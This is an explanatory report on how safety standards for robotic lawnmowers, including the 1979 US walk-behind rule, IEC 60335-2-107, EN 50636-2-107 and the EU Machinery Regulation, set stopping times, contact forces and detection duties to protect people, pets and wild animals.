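# How safety standards make robotic mowers and other home robots stop for people and animals

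## From a mower with an operator to a mower without one

A robotic lawnmower is a battery-powered machine that cuts grass without an operator guiding it. It usually runs on a schedule, often with nobody watching, on lawns that children, pets and wild animals also use. The people who write its safety standards have to decide what should happen when the mower meets a person or an animal, and express that in quantities a test laboratory can measure, such as how many seconds the blades may take to stop, how hard a bumper may press, and how far an artificial foot may slide under the casing. Similar standards exist for robot vacuum cleaners and other home robots. The mower is a good place to start because its ordinary work requires fast blades close to the ground, and because we can compare its rules with an older, well-documented rule for mowers that people push to see what changed when the operator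 was removed.

A robotic mower is mechanically simple. A blade assembly, which the standards call the *cutting means* and this report calls the "blades", spins under the casing. Motors and wheels, together called the *traction drive*, move the mower across the grass. The owner marks out a *working area*. On older models, this means laying a border wire around the lawn, which the mower detects as it approaches. Many newer models find their position by satellite navigation or cameras instead. A charging station sits at the edge of the working area.

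On a typical run, the mower leaves its station, starts its blades, and drives until it reaches the boundary or an obstacle, then turns and continues in another direction. When the battery runs low, it returns to the station to recharge and later sets out again. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021), the international safety standard for these machines, calls this *automatic mode* and defines it as "autonomous operation of the machine without the use of a manual controller". Steering the mower by hand is therefore not automatic mode. Older machines relied heavily on the manual controller for safety.

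### The American rule of 1979

In 1973 the Outdoor Power Equipment Institute (OPEI), the trade body of the American mower industry, petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a mandatory safety standard. Consumers Union drafted one through committees of industry and consumer representatives. CPSC voted to issue its version in 1979 and announced that it would take effect at the end of 1981, but later postponed the date. The performance requirements apply to rotary mowers built after 30 June 1982.

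CPSC's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (1979) has two main parts. The better known covers the blade control, a lever or bar on the handle. The blade must not turn until the operator works this control, must be driven only while the operator stays in contact with it, and must stop completely within 3.0 seconds of release. Restarting takes a further, distinct action, so that an accidental squeeze does not start the blade. To test the stopping time, a laboratory runs the mower at maximum speed for at least six minutes, releases the control and times the blade.

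In the other part of the test, which concerns feet, a tester pushes a foot probe, an artificial foot of fixed shape, under the edge of the mower with its sole on the ground. The tester stops pushing when the housing lifts or the horizontal force reaches 4 pounds (17.8 newtons), then tips the toe up as far as it will go while pulling the probe out. The housing is at its highest setting and the blade at its lowest, which is the worst combination for a foot. The probe must not enter the path of the blade or push any part of the mower into it. The test must cover at least a 120-degree arc at the rear, where the operator walks.

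When CPSC announced the vote, it explained that the foot probe requirement addresses injuries that happen while the operator is in the mowing position, and the blade control requirement addresses those that happen after the operator has left it. A shield separates the operator's foot from the blade while both hands are on the handle. If the operator lets go, perhaps to clear a clump of wet grass, the blade should stop before a hand reaches it.

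Hands were the larger problem. From 1977 data, the Commission estimated that blades caused about 77,000 contact injuries a year, including 7,300 finger amputations and 2,600 toe amputations. It expected the rule to prevent about 60,000 of these injuries a year or make them less severe, with the blade control accounting for 46,500 and the foot probe and related shield requirements for 13,000. Complying would add about $35 to the price of an average mower. The blade control would add slightly more to retail prices each year ($167 million) than it would save in injury costs ($165 million), though the savings figure leaves out pain and suffering. The shields would add $22 million a year to prices and save $46 million.

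The figure of 60,000 is a forecast, not a count of injuries the rule prevented. The Commission estimated how many injuries would have been avoided in 1977 if every mower in use had already complied. It put the useful life of a mower at about eight years, so even an accurate forecast would have taken most of the 1980s to come true. The figure is good evidence of what the Commission expected the rule to achieve.

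A dispute over the standard bears on any device of this kind, because users may disable a safety control that annoys them. The cheapest way to stop a mower's blade is to stop the engine, but the operator of a pull-cord mower must then pull the cord again after every pause. The Commission expected people to disable the blade control to avoid this, so it required either a power restart or a mechanism that stops the blade while the engine keeps running. Congress overruled it in 1981. Pull-cord mowers may now stop the engine along with the blade, provided that the starting control is within 24 inches of the top of the handle or a foot shield runs all the way around the housing. Both sides accepted the need for a blade control but disagreed about how much nuisance users would tolerate before disabling it.

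The rule is still in use. CPSC's *DR Power Equipment Recalls Lawn Mowers Due to Risk of Serious Injury* announced the recall of about 320 walk-behind mowers that violated it.

### What the handle was doing

The lever on a walk-behind mower detects the operator's hand, but nothing on the mower detects a person near the blade. The rule uses the grip as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, for where the rest of the operator's body is. It is a very good proxy because an operator holding the handle is at the handle's length from the blade, on the side with the shield. The lever needs no electronics, and the Commission put its cost at about $3 a mower, though the machinery that stops the blade cost much more.

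The operator can also see people approaching. The minimum foot probe test covers only the rear of the mower, so it does not protect a child who runs up to the front. That child depends on the operator to notice and let go of the handle or turn the mower away. The rule has no clause about this because, with an operator at the handle, it did not need one.

The requirements for a mower with an operator do not work on a mower without one. A blade that turns only while somebody holds a control will never turn on a robot in automatic mode. If the drafters drop that clause but keep the three-second limit, the limit has no starting point, because it runs from the moment the operator's hand leaves the lever, which never happens on a robot. A signal from one of the robot's own sensors has to start the clock instead. An obstruction sensor detects a person or object in the way, a lift sensor detects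 that the mower has left the ground, and a tilt sensor detects that it has tipped past a set angle. Each measures something other than the presence of a person, and most of the difficulty in the robot standards comes from that difference.

A less obvious and arguably more serious change is in what the mower does when it receives no signal. With a hold-to-run lever, it stops. If the operator faints, trips, walks off or forgets about the mower, the lever springs back and the blade halts. A robot that relies on a sensor keeps going when there is no signal, so if it fails to detect a foot, it carries on as if the lawn were empty. Designers can partly address this by having the electronics check themselves, and the international standard has an annex on evaluating software. But a self-check can only find a broken sensor, and does not help when the sensor works but the foot did not press it.

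The wheels also matter more without an operator. The 1979 rule sets a stopping time for the blade but not for the machine's travel, which is reasonable when a person walks behind the mower and can hold it back. A robot drives itself towards whatever is in front of it, and it has no operator's side, so a foot can meet it from any direction. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2017) lists the international committee's revisions to its robot standard, including changes to the stopping time of the blades, the stopping of the traction drive and the restart procedure, and a new test using an artificial foot representing that of a standing child.

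### Whether the American rule covers robots

Going by its text, the CPSC standard for walk-behind power lawn mowers probably does not cover robotic mowers. CPSC defines a walk-behind mower as a grass-cutting machine with an engine or motor and a cutting width of at least 12 inches (305 mm) that is "normally controlled by an operator walking behind the mower". A robotic mower does not meet the last condition, and one that cuts less than 12 inches wide does not meet the width condition either.

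The paragraph on the rule's scope gives a shorter version of the definition, without the words about an operator, and a wide robot would fit that version. But if the rule did apply to such a robot, the robot would be illegal to sell, since nobody could ever hold the control. CPSC does not act as though that were the law. Its web page *Mowers* lists the American robotic mower standard among the voluntary standards and the 1979 rule separately, under regulations. The page does not state that robots are exempt, so the exclusion remains a reading of the definition, though a fairly safe one.

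A company that makes covered walk-behind mowers must certify, based on testing, that they comply with the rule, as CPSC's *Power Lawn Mowers Walk Behind* sets out. If the reading above is right, a company that makes robotic mowers has no such duty under this rule. OPEI (2020) published a voluntary standard for robotic mowers on 31 January of that year, and a newer edition has since replaced it. The same trade body asked for a mandatory rule in 1973. The American standard is a modified adoption of an international one.

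### Who writes the robot standards

The international standard for robotic mowers is IEC 60335-2-107. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is made up of national committees, and any that are interested may sit on the technical committees that draft its standards. Technical committee 116, which covers the safety of motor-operated electric tools, wrote this one. It belongs to IEC 60335, a family of standards for household appliances. Part 1 holds the general requirements, and Part 2-107 adds to or replaces its clauses where a robotic mower needs something different. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2012) was the first edition. A second followed in December 2017, with amendments in February 2020 and November 2021.

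An IEC standard has no legal force of its own. IEC describes its publications as "recommendations for international use", and it certifies no products itself. According to the introduction to the mower standard, a mower that meets every requirement may still fail if examiners find that another feature impairs safety. Examiners may also judge an unfamiliar design by the intent of the requirements and accept it if it is substantially equivalent. The committee evidently knew that its measurements only approximate safety.

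Europe gave this recommendation legal weight. CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, had a mandate from the European Commission and the European Free Trade Association to write a standard that would support EU law. Its working group on garden appliances revised the 2012 IEC text to fit the EU's Machinery Directive, which sets essential health and safety requirements for machines. The resulting standard, EN 50636-2-107, appeared in January 2015. The British edition, BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2020), reproduces it with two later amendments. The European and international standards are therefore similar, but they have different numbers and slightly different wording.

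The directive states in general terms what a safe machine must achieve, and standards supply the detail. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal as a way of meeting such requirements, and a product that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following the standard is optional. BSI reprints CENELEC's statement that compliance is "one means of conforming" to the directive. But a company that does not follow the standard cannot rely on its test results and has to show by other means that its mower is safe enough. In practice, the committee's numbers therefore strongly influence how mowers are built.

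National bodies have less freedom. CENELEC's members, from 33 countries when the standard came out, must adopt a European standard without alteration even if they voted against it. The UK committee voted against the first amendment because it thought the 60-degree angle at which the lift sensor operates was excessive, making the requirement too lax. BSI (2018) was obliged to publish the text anyway, and recorded the objection in the foreword to its edition.

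Changes to the international standard also take years to reach the European one. DIN/DKE's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021) describes a third European amendment, which brings in the major changes from the IEC's 2017 edition and its 2020 amendment. According to a Czech database of harmonised standards, Information system Product regulation's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015), manufacturers could rely on the European standard without that amendment until 11 October 2023. Some of what the IEC committee settled in December 2017 therefore took nearly six years to become a condition of the legal presumption of conformity. Part of the delay is deliberate, because the committee advises countries to wait at least 36 months before they adopt a new text, so that factories and laboratories can prepare. In January 2027, Regulation 2023/1230 also replaces the Machinery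 Directive, the law behind the European standard.

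## Deciding whom and what the rule protects

A committee writing a safety standard has to decide which people and animals to protect before it can choose a stopping time or the shape of an artificial test foot. A gap that keeps out an adult's shoe may let in a toddler's toes, and a bumper stiff enough not to trigger on tall grass may also fail to trigger on a hedgehog. This decision belongs in the standard's scope clause, which is short and largely concerns voltages and engine types. According to the introduction to BSI's edition of the European mower standard, EN 50636-2-107, the scope determines how far the document covers hazards.

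### What the European standard covers

The standard applies to robotic mowers with rotating blades and a battery of no more than 75 volts, together with their peripherals. It covers "all the significant hazards" that arise when people use the machines as intended or misuse them in reasonably foreseeable ways.

Because the standard covers foreseeable misuse, a manufacturer cannot narrow the standard's scope by writing a stricter manual. If the manual tells the owner to keep children off the lawn while the mower runs, a child on the lawn falls outside the intended use, but the hazard stays within the scope because anyone could foresee it. Similarly, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive, requires designers to remove hazards where they can, then add protective measures, and only then warn users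 about any remaining risk.

Animals are hard to fit into this scheme because the Regulation defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A cat that stalks a moving mower is behaving predictably, but it is neither human nor using the mower. If the standard covers the cat, it must be because a spinning blade is a significant hazard to anything that touches it.

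The wording allows that reading, since the scope clause does not specify who might suffer the hazard and so is not limited to operators, bystanders or even people. The Regulation also defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, without specifying whose. But it defines a danger zone as a place where "a person" is at risk, and it has a term for an exposed person but none for an exposed animal. An engineer who uses these definitions in a risk assessment will think mostly about people.

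### Whether the environmental exclusion covers wild animals

Under its scope clause, the European standard is also "not applicable to EMC and environmental hazards (except noise)". EMC, or electromagnetic compatibility, mainly means that a device should neither cause radio interference nor fail because of it. The text does not show whether the committee considered hedgehogs and meant to exclude them under "environmental hazards".

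In the international version, IEC reports that EMC and environmental aspects, except noise, "have not been considered in this standard". This wording describes what the committee worked on, whereas the European sentence limits what the standard applies to. Neither version mentions animals.

The exception for noise is the best clue to the drafters' intent, because they would not have needed it unless noise would otherwise have counted as environmental. This suggests that they were thinking of what a machine gives off into its surroundings. On this reading, the exclusion does not cover blade injuries. A hedgehog's wound is a mechanical injury, and the standard neither includes nor excludes it.

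Another mundane explanation is the narrow scope of the law. Under the Regulation, the essential requirements on environmental protection apply only to machinery that spreads pesticides and other plant protection products. The Machinery Directive was already similar when CENELEC wrote the mower standard, because a 2009 amendment had added rules for pesticide machinery. A mower standard written to support the Directive therefore had few environmental requirements to address.

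On the other hand, wild animals are part of the environment in ordinary English, and a manufacturer could cite the exclusion if someone complained that a compliant mower had killed one. The wording does not rule out that reading. A laboratory gets the same result on either reading, because the scope clause does not require it to check what happens to a hedgehog.

### "All persons" in the 2026 draft

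IEC's committee has also drafted a standard for robotic mowers in a different family, IEC 62841, which covers power tools and garden machinery. The draft, IEC's *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026), covers hazards "encountered by all persons" in normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Its scope includes one sentence on who might be hurt and several paragraphs on batteries. The draft also raises the voltage limit from 75 to 250 volts, which allows for larger machines.

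"All persons" in the draft plainly includes the visitor, the neighbour's child and the person asleep on the grass, none of whom the current scope mentions. But the draft mentions only people, while the current clause doesn't specify who or what might be harmed. A reader could argue that a cat falls within the current scope, but would find that harder under the draft.

The phrase may be standard wording that the committee uses across this family of standards, since it would suit a drill as well as a mower, so it is weak evidence of what the committee intended. The draft scope also has no sentence excluding environmental hazards, but that omission does not show that the committee now wants to protect wildlife.

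IEC's fuller scope text excludes machines with a provision for a person to ride on them. The scope still covers a child climbing onto an ordinary robotic mower, because the mower has no such provision and the misuse is easy to foresee. The current international standard already includes a warning sign against riding on the machine.

### Whom EU machinery law protects

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the law above the European standard, is more explicit. It requires member states to keep machinery off the market if it endangers people or, "where appropriate", domestic animals or property when the owner installs, maintains and uses it properly, or under other conditions that people can reasonably foresee. The mention of foreseeable conditions suits animals better than the term "misuse" does, because people can expect a dog to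 be on a lawn.

The new Regulation keeps these classes. Its first article provides for a high level of protection for persons, "where appropriate" for domestic animals and property, and "where applicable" for the environment. The 2009 amendment on pesticide machinery had already added the environment to the Directive. Under a recital in the explanatory preamble, domestic animals include farm animals. The law therefore protects a pet rabbit and a free-range hen, but it covers a wild rabbit in the same garden at most as part of "the environment", which gives the animal very little protection because the environmental requirements do not apply to mowers.

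The European Union also does not spell out when protecting a domestic animal is "appropriate", so the manufacturer, who must carry out the risk assessment, has to judge this first. It is hard to see how a manufacturer could justify leaving pets out of that assessment for a machine that drives unattended around family gardens. Still, many of the Regulation's detailed provisions focus on people. For example, when the Commission considers whether a type of machine needs stricter assessment, the criteria include how severely a person would suffer and how many people could be affected, but not harm to animals.

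In practice, the authorities treat robotic mowers as machinery, since the EU has cited the mower standard under the old Directive. It is still open to question whether this law covers them, because, like the old Directive, it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment laws, and the mower standard has "household and similar appliances" in its title. A robot vacuum cleaner is much more clearly a household appliance, so the Regulation's duties towards domestic animals probably do not apply to it.

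### The duty to detect domestic animals

The Regulation's most specific protection for animals is in its rules for *autonomous mobile machinery*. This is mobile machinery with a mode in which it maintains all its essential safety functions throughout its travel and working area, without permanent interaction from an operator. A robotic mower in automatic mode seems to fit this definition.

Such a machine must meet one or both of two conditions, depending on the risk assessment. The first is that it works in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge. The second is that it carries devices that detect people, domestic animals and "any other obstacle in its vicinity", where these could endanger people, domestic animals or the safe operation of the machine.

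Few gardens would meet the first condition. The 2021 amendment to the text published by BSI requires the mower to stay in its working area and overshoot the boundary by no more than its own length. This protects anyone outside the boundary, but a boundary wire or stored map doesn't stop a toddler or a dog from walking in. Most manufacturers will therefore have to rely on detection.

The detection clause requires a mower to detect a cat that is at risk, but danger to a hedgehog does not create the same duty. A hedgehog can only be an "other obstacle", which the mower must detect only if it puts a person, a domestic animal or the machine's own operation at risk.

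The mower standard's terms make fewer distinctions. A 2023 draft amendment to the BSI text defines an obstruction sensor as a device that senses "a person or obstruction", with or without contact. Under that definition, a cat, a hedgehog and a flowerpot are all obstructions. A sensor that stops the mower for a flowerpot may well stop it for a cat, but no one has to check, even though a cat is softer, lighter and more mobile.

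The Regulation also partly restores the supervision that a person holding the handle used to provide. An autonomous machine must, "where relevant", have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. The machine must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or send it to a safe position, and only while able to see the working area, directly or indirectly. Under a strict reading, an owner at the office could not start the mower from a phone unless a camera showed the lawn. How far these requirements apply to mowers in private gardens depends on how "where relevant" is interpreted.

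Manufacturers that use AI for detection will face further requirements. A regulation that took effect in July 2026 requires the Commission to add the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to the machinery law by August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. But the UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) sets out a narrow test for "high-risk". The AI must either act as a safety component or be able to endanger health and safety if it fails. The machine must also belong to a category that already requires outside assessment. The memorandum describes a safety component as one that reduces risks to persons or property, so a camera system used only to steer around hedgehogs would probably not qualify.

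### Who is named and who is tested

The classes the law names do not match those the tests represent. In the table, the middle column covers only the scope clause and the draft definition of an obstruction sensor. It leaves out warnings to the owner, which may well mention pets, because a warning does not make the mower stop. The last column follows the list of figures in the 2021 international standard.

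| | EU machinery law | Scope clause and sensor definition | Probe that represents them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Named, as "persons" | "A person" | Adult foot |
| Children | Included in "persons" | "A person" | Feet of a standing and a kneeling child |
| Pets | Named, "where appropriate" | At most an "obstruction" | None listed |
| Wild animals | Not named | At most an "obstruction" | None listed |
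| Property | Named, "where appropriate" | At most an "obstruction" | None listed |

The law includes children under "persons" without singling them out, but the committee built separate test probes for them. No probe represents pets, even though the law mentions them. Property has no probe either, though the test for thrown objects probably protects windows as well as people.

There are decent reasons to test mowers with a model of a child's foot but not with models of animals. A laboratory needs a test object that gives the same result every time, and children's feet vary far less than animals do. A probe for a hedgehog would not represent a tortoise or a sleeping cat. Each new probe also adds cost and may force designers to raise or lower the casing's skirt, which affects how well the mower cuts. But these reasons do not show that a mower that passes is safe around animals. Only injury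 records or separate trials can settle whether protecting a child's foot also protects a smaller body.

The gap also matters legally, because the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements a standard covers. If the mower standard does not cover the risk to pets, a manufacturer cannot use its certificate to prove it has dealt with that risk.

### Bringing the mower standard into line with the Regulation

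The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some sources still give 14 January, the date in the text as first published. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, lists the change among the official corrections.

A revision of the mower standard is under way. *EN 50636-2-107 Edition 2* (2024), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), records a new project approved on 27 October 2024. The project's one-sentence scope gives its purpose as aligning the standard with the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements. The project is separate from the IEC draft, whose European catalogue entry lists no EU directive or regulation.

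The detection duty will be the hardest part to align. The drafters will have to decide whether a bumper that reacts on contact counts as detecting an animal "in its vicinity", and whether to test for domestic animals specifically or keep treating them as obstructions. They will also have to define supervision, since people buy these machines so that they don't have to watch them.

The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024) suggests what the Commission's staff wanted from standards under the new law. The standards should work equally well for people of any age, height or gender, which supports the use of child probes. Under the draft, general standards on machine safety should also protect domestic animals and biodiversity "as appropriate". "Biodiversity" is the only term in any of these texts that might cover hedgehogs for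 their own sake. It is weak support for protecting them, because the Commission had not adopted the draft when it circulated it, and a standard cannot add a duty that the Regulation does not contain.

The draft set 20 January 2026 as the deadline for the most urgent revisions. In October 2026 the official Czech database still listed the 2015 mower standard and its three amendments as harmonised under the old Directive. Unless the EU cites an updated text before the changeover, manufacturers will have to show by other means that their mowers meet the new duty to detect domestic animals.

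## Turning contact with a person into a command to stop

The third of those amendments, A3, which CENELEC approved in March 2021, contains most of the European rules on when a robotic mower must stop. It covers four events: the mower runs into something, somebody lifts or tips it, somebody presses its stop button, or it loses the signal it needs to recognise its working area. The blades must stop in the last three cases, but they may keep turning for several seconds when the mower runs into something.

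A3 treats a bump as a reason to stop moving forward rather than to stop the blades, probably because a mower often bumps into trees, walls and garden chairs and would cut very little grass if its blades stopped each time. The casing keeps the blades some distance behind its front edge, so they can't reach a leg touching that edge unless the mower moves forward that far.

### After a bump

When the obstruction sensor responds, the traction drive in the direction of travel must stop within

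t = D/v

where D is the distance from the front edge of the machine to the nearest point of the circle that the blade tips sweep, and v is the speed at which the machine approached.

A mower moving at speed v takes D/v seconds to cover the distance D. If the drive stops within that time, the blades cannot reach the place where the sensor met the leg, even if the mower kept moving at full speed until the drive stopped. A faster mower, or one with its blades closer to the edge, has less time to stop. A designer who wants more speed can move the blades further in or fit a drive that stops sooner.

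The guarantee depends on a few assumptions. The time starts when the sensor responds, but the mower may already have moved forward a little while its casing shifted on its mountings. On wet grass, the mower can keep sliding after its wheels stop. The formula also uses only the mower's speed, so it makes no allowance for a child running towards the machine. The mower normally stops with some distance to spare, but the rule does not require a margin.

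Once the drive has stopped, the mower must move away in a different direction so that the sensor clears within 3 seconds of its first response. If the sensor is still active after 3 seconds, the mower must stop its blades, which take additional time to slow down. If the mower pins someone's ankle against a wall, the blades may therefore turn for more than 3 seconds with only the casing between them and the ankle.

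Robotic mowers backed off in this way before A3. An early manual from Husqvarna, a Swedish manufacturer of robotic mowers, describes a machine that stops when it hits a firm object, backs up, turns left or right and drives on. The whole body acts as the bumper, and sensors beside the rear wheels, where the body attaches to the frame, detect when the body moves relative to the frame.

The sensors must work in every direction of travel, with two exceptions. With the blades running, the mower may move without sensing obstructions only as far as the distance from its leading edge to the blade circle. This is the same distance D, measured in the direction of travel, so the blades cannot reach anything that was outside the casing when the movement began. With the blades off, the mower may travel up to twice its own length without sensing obstructions, which presumably lets it reverse out of its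 charging station. A mower 60 cm long could therefore reverse up to 1.2 m and hit someone's leg without sensing it, though it could not cut them.

### A worked example

Suppose a mower travels at 0.5 m/s and its blade circle is 20 cm behind its front edge. At that speed, the blade circle would reach the point of contact 0.20/0.5 = 0.4 seconds after the front edge touches a person, so the drive has 0.4 seconds to stop. If the mower starts braking as soon as the sensor responds and slows evenly over the full 0.4 seconds, it travels 10 cm and stops with the blade circle 10 cm from the point of contact. If it takes 0.2 seconds to react and another 0.2 seconds to brake, it travels 15 cm, which leaves 5 cm.

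Suppose the rule required only that the blades stop within 2 seconds and did not mention the drive. In 2 seconds the mower would travel 1 m, five times the distance from its edge to its blades. Unless the leg or the casing held the mower back, the blades would reach the foot after 0.4 seconds and could keep turning for up to 1.6 seconds more. At this speed, a 2-second blade stop would therefore not protect a foot in the mower's path unless the drive stopped too.

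The table repeats the calculation for the same mower at other speeds. The last column gives the peak force the mower would exert on the spring-backed plate that laboratories use in the force test if its casing were completely rigid.

| Speed | Time for the drive to stop | Distance covered in 2 s at full speed | Kinetic energy | Peak force with a rigid casing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.67 s | 0.6 m | 0.5 J | 255 N |
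| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 s | 1.0 m | 1.5 J | 424 N |
| 0.7 m/s | 0.29 s | 1.4 m | 2.9 J | 594 N |
| 0.91 m/s | 0.22 s | 1.8 m | 5.0 J | 775 N |

### How hard the mower may hit

A3 limits the kinetic energy that a mower in automatic mode could transfer to an obstruction to 5 joules. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, so the 12 kg mower carries 1.5 J at 0.5 m/s and would reach the limit at about 0.91 m/s. A 40 kg machine would reach it at 0.5 m/s. The limit therefore matters mostly for heavy or fast machines.

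A3 also limits the force with which the mower may press against an obstruction to 260 newtons during the first half second after impact and 130 newtons after that, about the weight of 26 kg and 13 kg. The higher limit allows for a brief knock. The clause adds an awkward phrase to this limit, "and a minimum of 50 N is exceeded", which probably means that the half second begins once the force has passed 50 N, so that a light first touch does not start the timing.

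A note in the clause refers to ISO/TS 15066 for guidance on force values. That specification covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people, who are normally adults. The note does not explain how the committee decided that similar values would suit a two-year-old on a lawn.

The 2021 amendment to the international IEC standard specifies a test in which the mower drives on a level surface into a rigid plate about 9 cm across, no more than 15 cm above the ground. A spring behind the plate takes 60 newtons to compress by 1 mm, and an instrument records the force. The laboratory runs the test five times and averages the peak forces. Averaging reduces measurement noise, but it also lets a mower exceed the limit in one run and still pass. For example, four runs at 240 N and one at 300 N average 252 N.

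For most mowers, the force limit is stricter than the energy limit. If a rigid mower of mass m and speed v transfers all its kinetic energy to a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is v√(mk). For the 12 kg mower at 0.5 m/s, that force is 424 N, far above the limit, although its kinetic energy of 1.5 J is well below the 5 J limit. With a rigid casing, it would have to slow to about 0.3 m/s to meet the force limit. A real mower can go faster because part of it gives way on impact. Absorbing 1.5 J at a steady 260 N takes about 6 mm of movement, which a soft bumper or a casing on flexible mountings can provide.

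The 130 N limit for sustained pushing hardly constrains a light mower, because its wheels would usually slip before pushing that hard. With a coefficient of friction of 1, a 12 kg mower can push with at most about 118 N. Heavier mowers, or those with spiked wheels, could exceed the limit if the drive kept running.

European and international texts differ on the 5 J energy limit. The European committee already had it in its July 2020 draft, but IEC's 2021 clause does not contain it. In August 2023 CENELEC circulated a draft fourth amendment that would replace the whole clause with one that follows IEC's wording and omits the limit. The foreword gives no technical reason for dropping the limit, only the explanation that the draft brings in IEC's change.

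Dropping the 5 J limit would make little difference to a small mower with a stiff casing, because it would reach the force limit first. But a heavy machine with a deep, soft bumper could stay under 260 N and still carry enough energy to knock a small child over. CENELEC's *Sicherheit elektrischer Geräte für den Hausgebrauch und ähnliche Zwecke* (2026), a catalogue entry for the fourth amendment, gives a publication date of 16 July 2026 but lists the text as not published. Only the first three amendments were harmonised in October 2026, so the 5 J limit still counted towards the presumption of conformity then.

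The design of the contact surface also matters, since a force of 200 N does more damage through a sharp edge than through a flat surface. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2020) requires rounded edges on every protrusion and limits narrow ones to 5 mm. It also requires the surface that strikes an obstruction to be no more than 150 mm above the ground.

### Bodies too light to trigger the sensor

IEC's clause limits the force a mower may exert but does not require its sensor to respond to small forces. The plate in the test does not move, so the force builds up until either the sensor responds or the wheels slip. A 1 kg hedgehog, however, slides across the ground at a push of about 10 N, even with a coefficient of friction of 1. A mower whose sensor needs 40 N would do very well in the force test but could push the hedgehog along without the sensor responding.

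If the sensor does not respond, the drive gets no command to stop, and none of the time limits, including the 3-second one, begin. What happens to the hedgehog then depends on whether it ends up in front of the casing or under it. A sleeping cat or a baby's hand may also offer too little resistance to trigger the sensor, though a heavier body offers more.

Manufacturers can make bumpers much more sensitive than the test requires, and many probably do, because a mower that pushes against flowerpots with 200 N would annoy its owner. They can also use a non-contact sensor, provided it detects a small cylinder that the standard specifies. But a manufacturer that relies on contact can comply with a bumper that only fairly heavy or firmly planted objects will trigger.

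### When the contact continues

The international texts add a 10-second limit, which is easy to confuse with the drive stop at D/v. IEC's 2020 amendment requires the traction drive to stop on a command from the manual stop, the manual controller, the lift sensor, the tilt sensor, or the obstruction sensor "when activated for more than 10 s". Read alone, this requirement seems to let a mower push against a person for 10 seconds before its wheels must stop.

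The 2021 amendment shows that this is a separate requirement. The drive in the direction of the obstruction must still stop within D/v, and the mower must then try to leave by another route. If the obstruction sensor is still active 10 seconds after the machine stops, the whole drive must shut down. By then the mower has failed to free itself, and further attempts might make things worse.

When a mower traps a person, the IEC's sequence starts by stopping the forward drive within a fraction of a second. The mower then tries to back away. Three seconds after the first response, the command to stop the blades takes effect, and after about 10 seconds the wheels shut down too. The mower then stays where it is until someone frees the person and restarts it. The 2023 European draft adopts the same 10-second rule.

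### Lifting and tilting

The casing protects people only while it is close to the ground. If someone lifts the mower or it climbs onto an object, a hand or foot can get underneath. A3 therefore requires the blades to stop within 2 seconds of a lift or tilt sensor responding. If the mower then tries to free itself, it must move away in a different direction and keep its blades still.

Two seconds is shorter than the 3.0 seconds in the American rule, but a hand moving at 1 m/s covers 0.20 m in a fifth of a second. A child who tips up the edge and reaches straight in could therefore touch the blades well before they have to stop. The limit works better for someone who lifts the mower with both hands and turns it over to look at it. A safety sign tells the owner to remove or operate the disabling device before lifting the mower, and the sensor is meant for people who ignore the sign or cannot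 read it.

Detecting a lift is also difficult because people rarely raise a machine evenly. According to a patent text published by the European Patent Office, a mower with separate sensors for collisions and lifts needs many detectors, some to register a knock from any side and others to register a partial lift at any corner. The standards allow manufacturers to use a single device that responds to several kinds of movement. They also allow purely mechanical devices. In a common design, the body rests on a chassis, a sensor monitors the gap between the two, and the electronics cut power to the blade motor when the gap widens.

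IEC's 2020 amendment also requires a *rollover sensor*, which must prevent the drive and the blades from starting while the mower is upside down. The amendment removes this sensor from the clause on blade stopping time, possibly because the tilt sensor should already have stopped the blades before the mower has turned over. The laboratory tests the rollover sensor by turning the mower over near the boundary of the working area and trying to start it.

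### The British objection

The UK committee's objection to the lift sensor's 60-degree angle dates from the original, unamended standard. BSI recorded both the objection and the committee's vote against approval in the foreword to the 2015 edition. The 2018 edition repeats the objection almost word for word, but it is not clear whether the committee voted again.

The objection has some merit. Suppose the clause lets somebody tilt a 60 cm mower to 60 degrees, with one end on the ground, before the lift sensor has to respond. The raised end would be 52 cm above the grass, leaving the underside exposed. Even at 20 degrees it would be about 21 cm up, which is enough room for an arm. Once the sensor responded, the blades would have another 2 seconds to stop.

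Slopes alone don't justify an angle of 60 degrees, because very few lawns are as steep as even 45 degrees, which is a climb of 1 m for every 1 m along the ground. A generous angle does have a practical benefit, since a mower that stops whenever it crosses a bank or a tree root needs constant attention. The main worry in the American dispute over blade controls was that people disable safety devices that annoy them.

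A better defence would be that another sensor responds first. A tilt sensor set to 35 degrees, for example, would stop the blades long before the lift sensor had to, so the lift sensor's angle would matter much less. Neither of BSI's forewords includes this argument, a reply from CENELEC, or the angle the UK committee would have accepted. The objection seems reasonable, but its practical importance depends on how manufacturers set the two sensors.

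### The stop button

Every mower must have a prominent manual stop button on its top surface that works with a single action. Under A3, the button must be at least 35 mm across at its narrowest, and at least a fifth of its surface must stand 5 mm or more above its surroundings. Pressing the raised part must take no more than 30 N, roughly the weight of a 3 kg bag of flour. The button must override every other control and stop all moving parts.

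These dimensions help someone in a panic to find the button and hit it with a palm. CENELEC's July 2020 draft also required a surface of at least 700 square millimetres. The final amendment left this out, which made little difference because a round button 35 mm wide already has an area of about 960 square millimetres.

The manual stop is a robotic mower's closest equivalent to the lever on a walk-behind mower, but someone has to walk up to the robot and press it. It helps an adult who sees a problem coming, but not a toddler or a dog alone with the machine.

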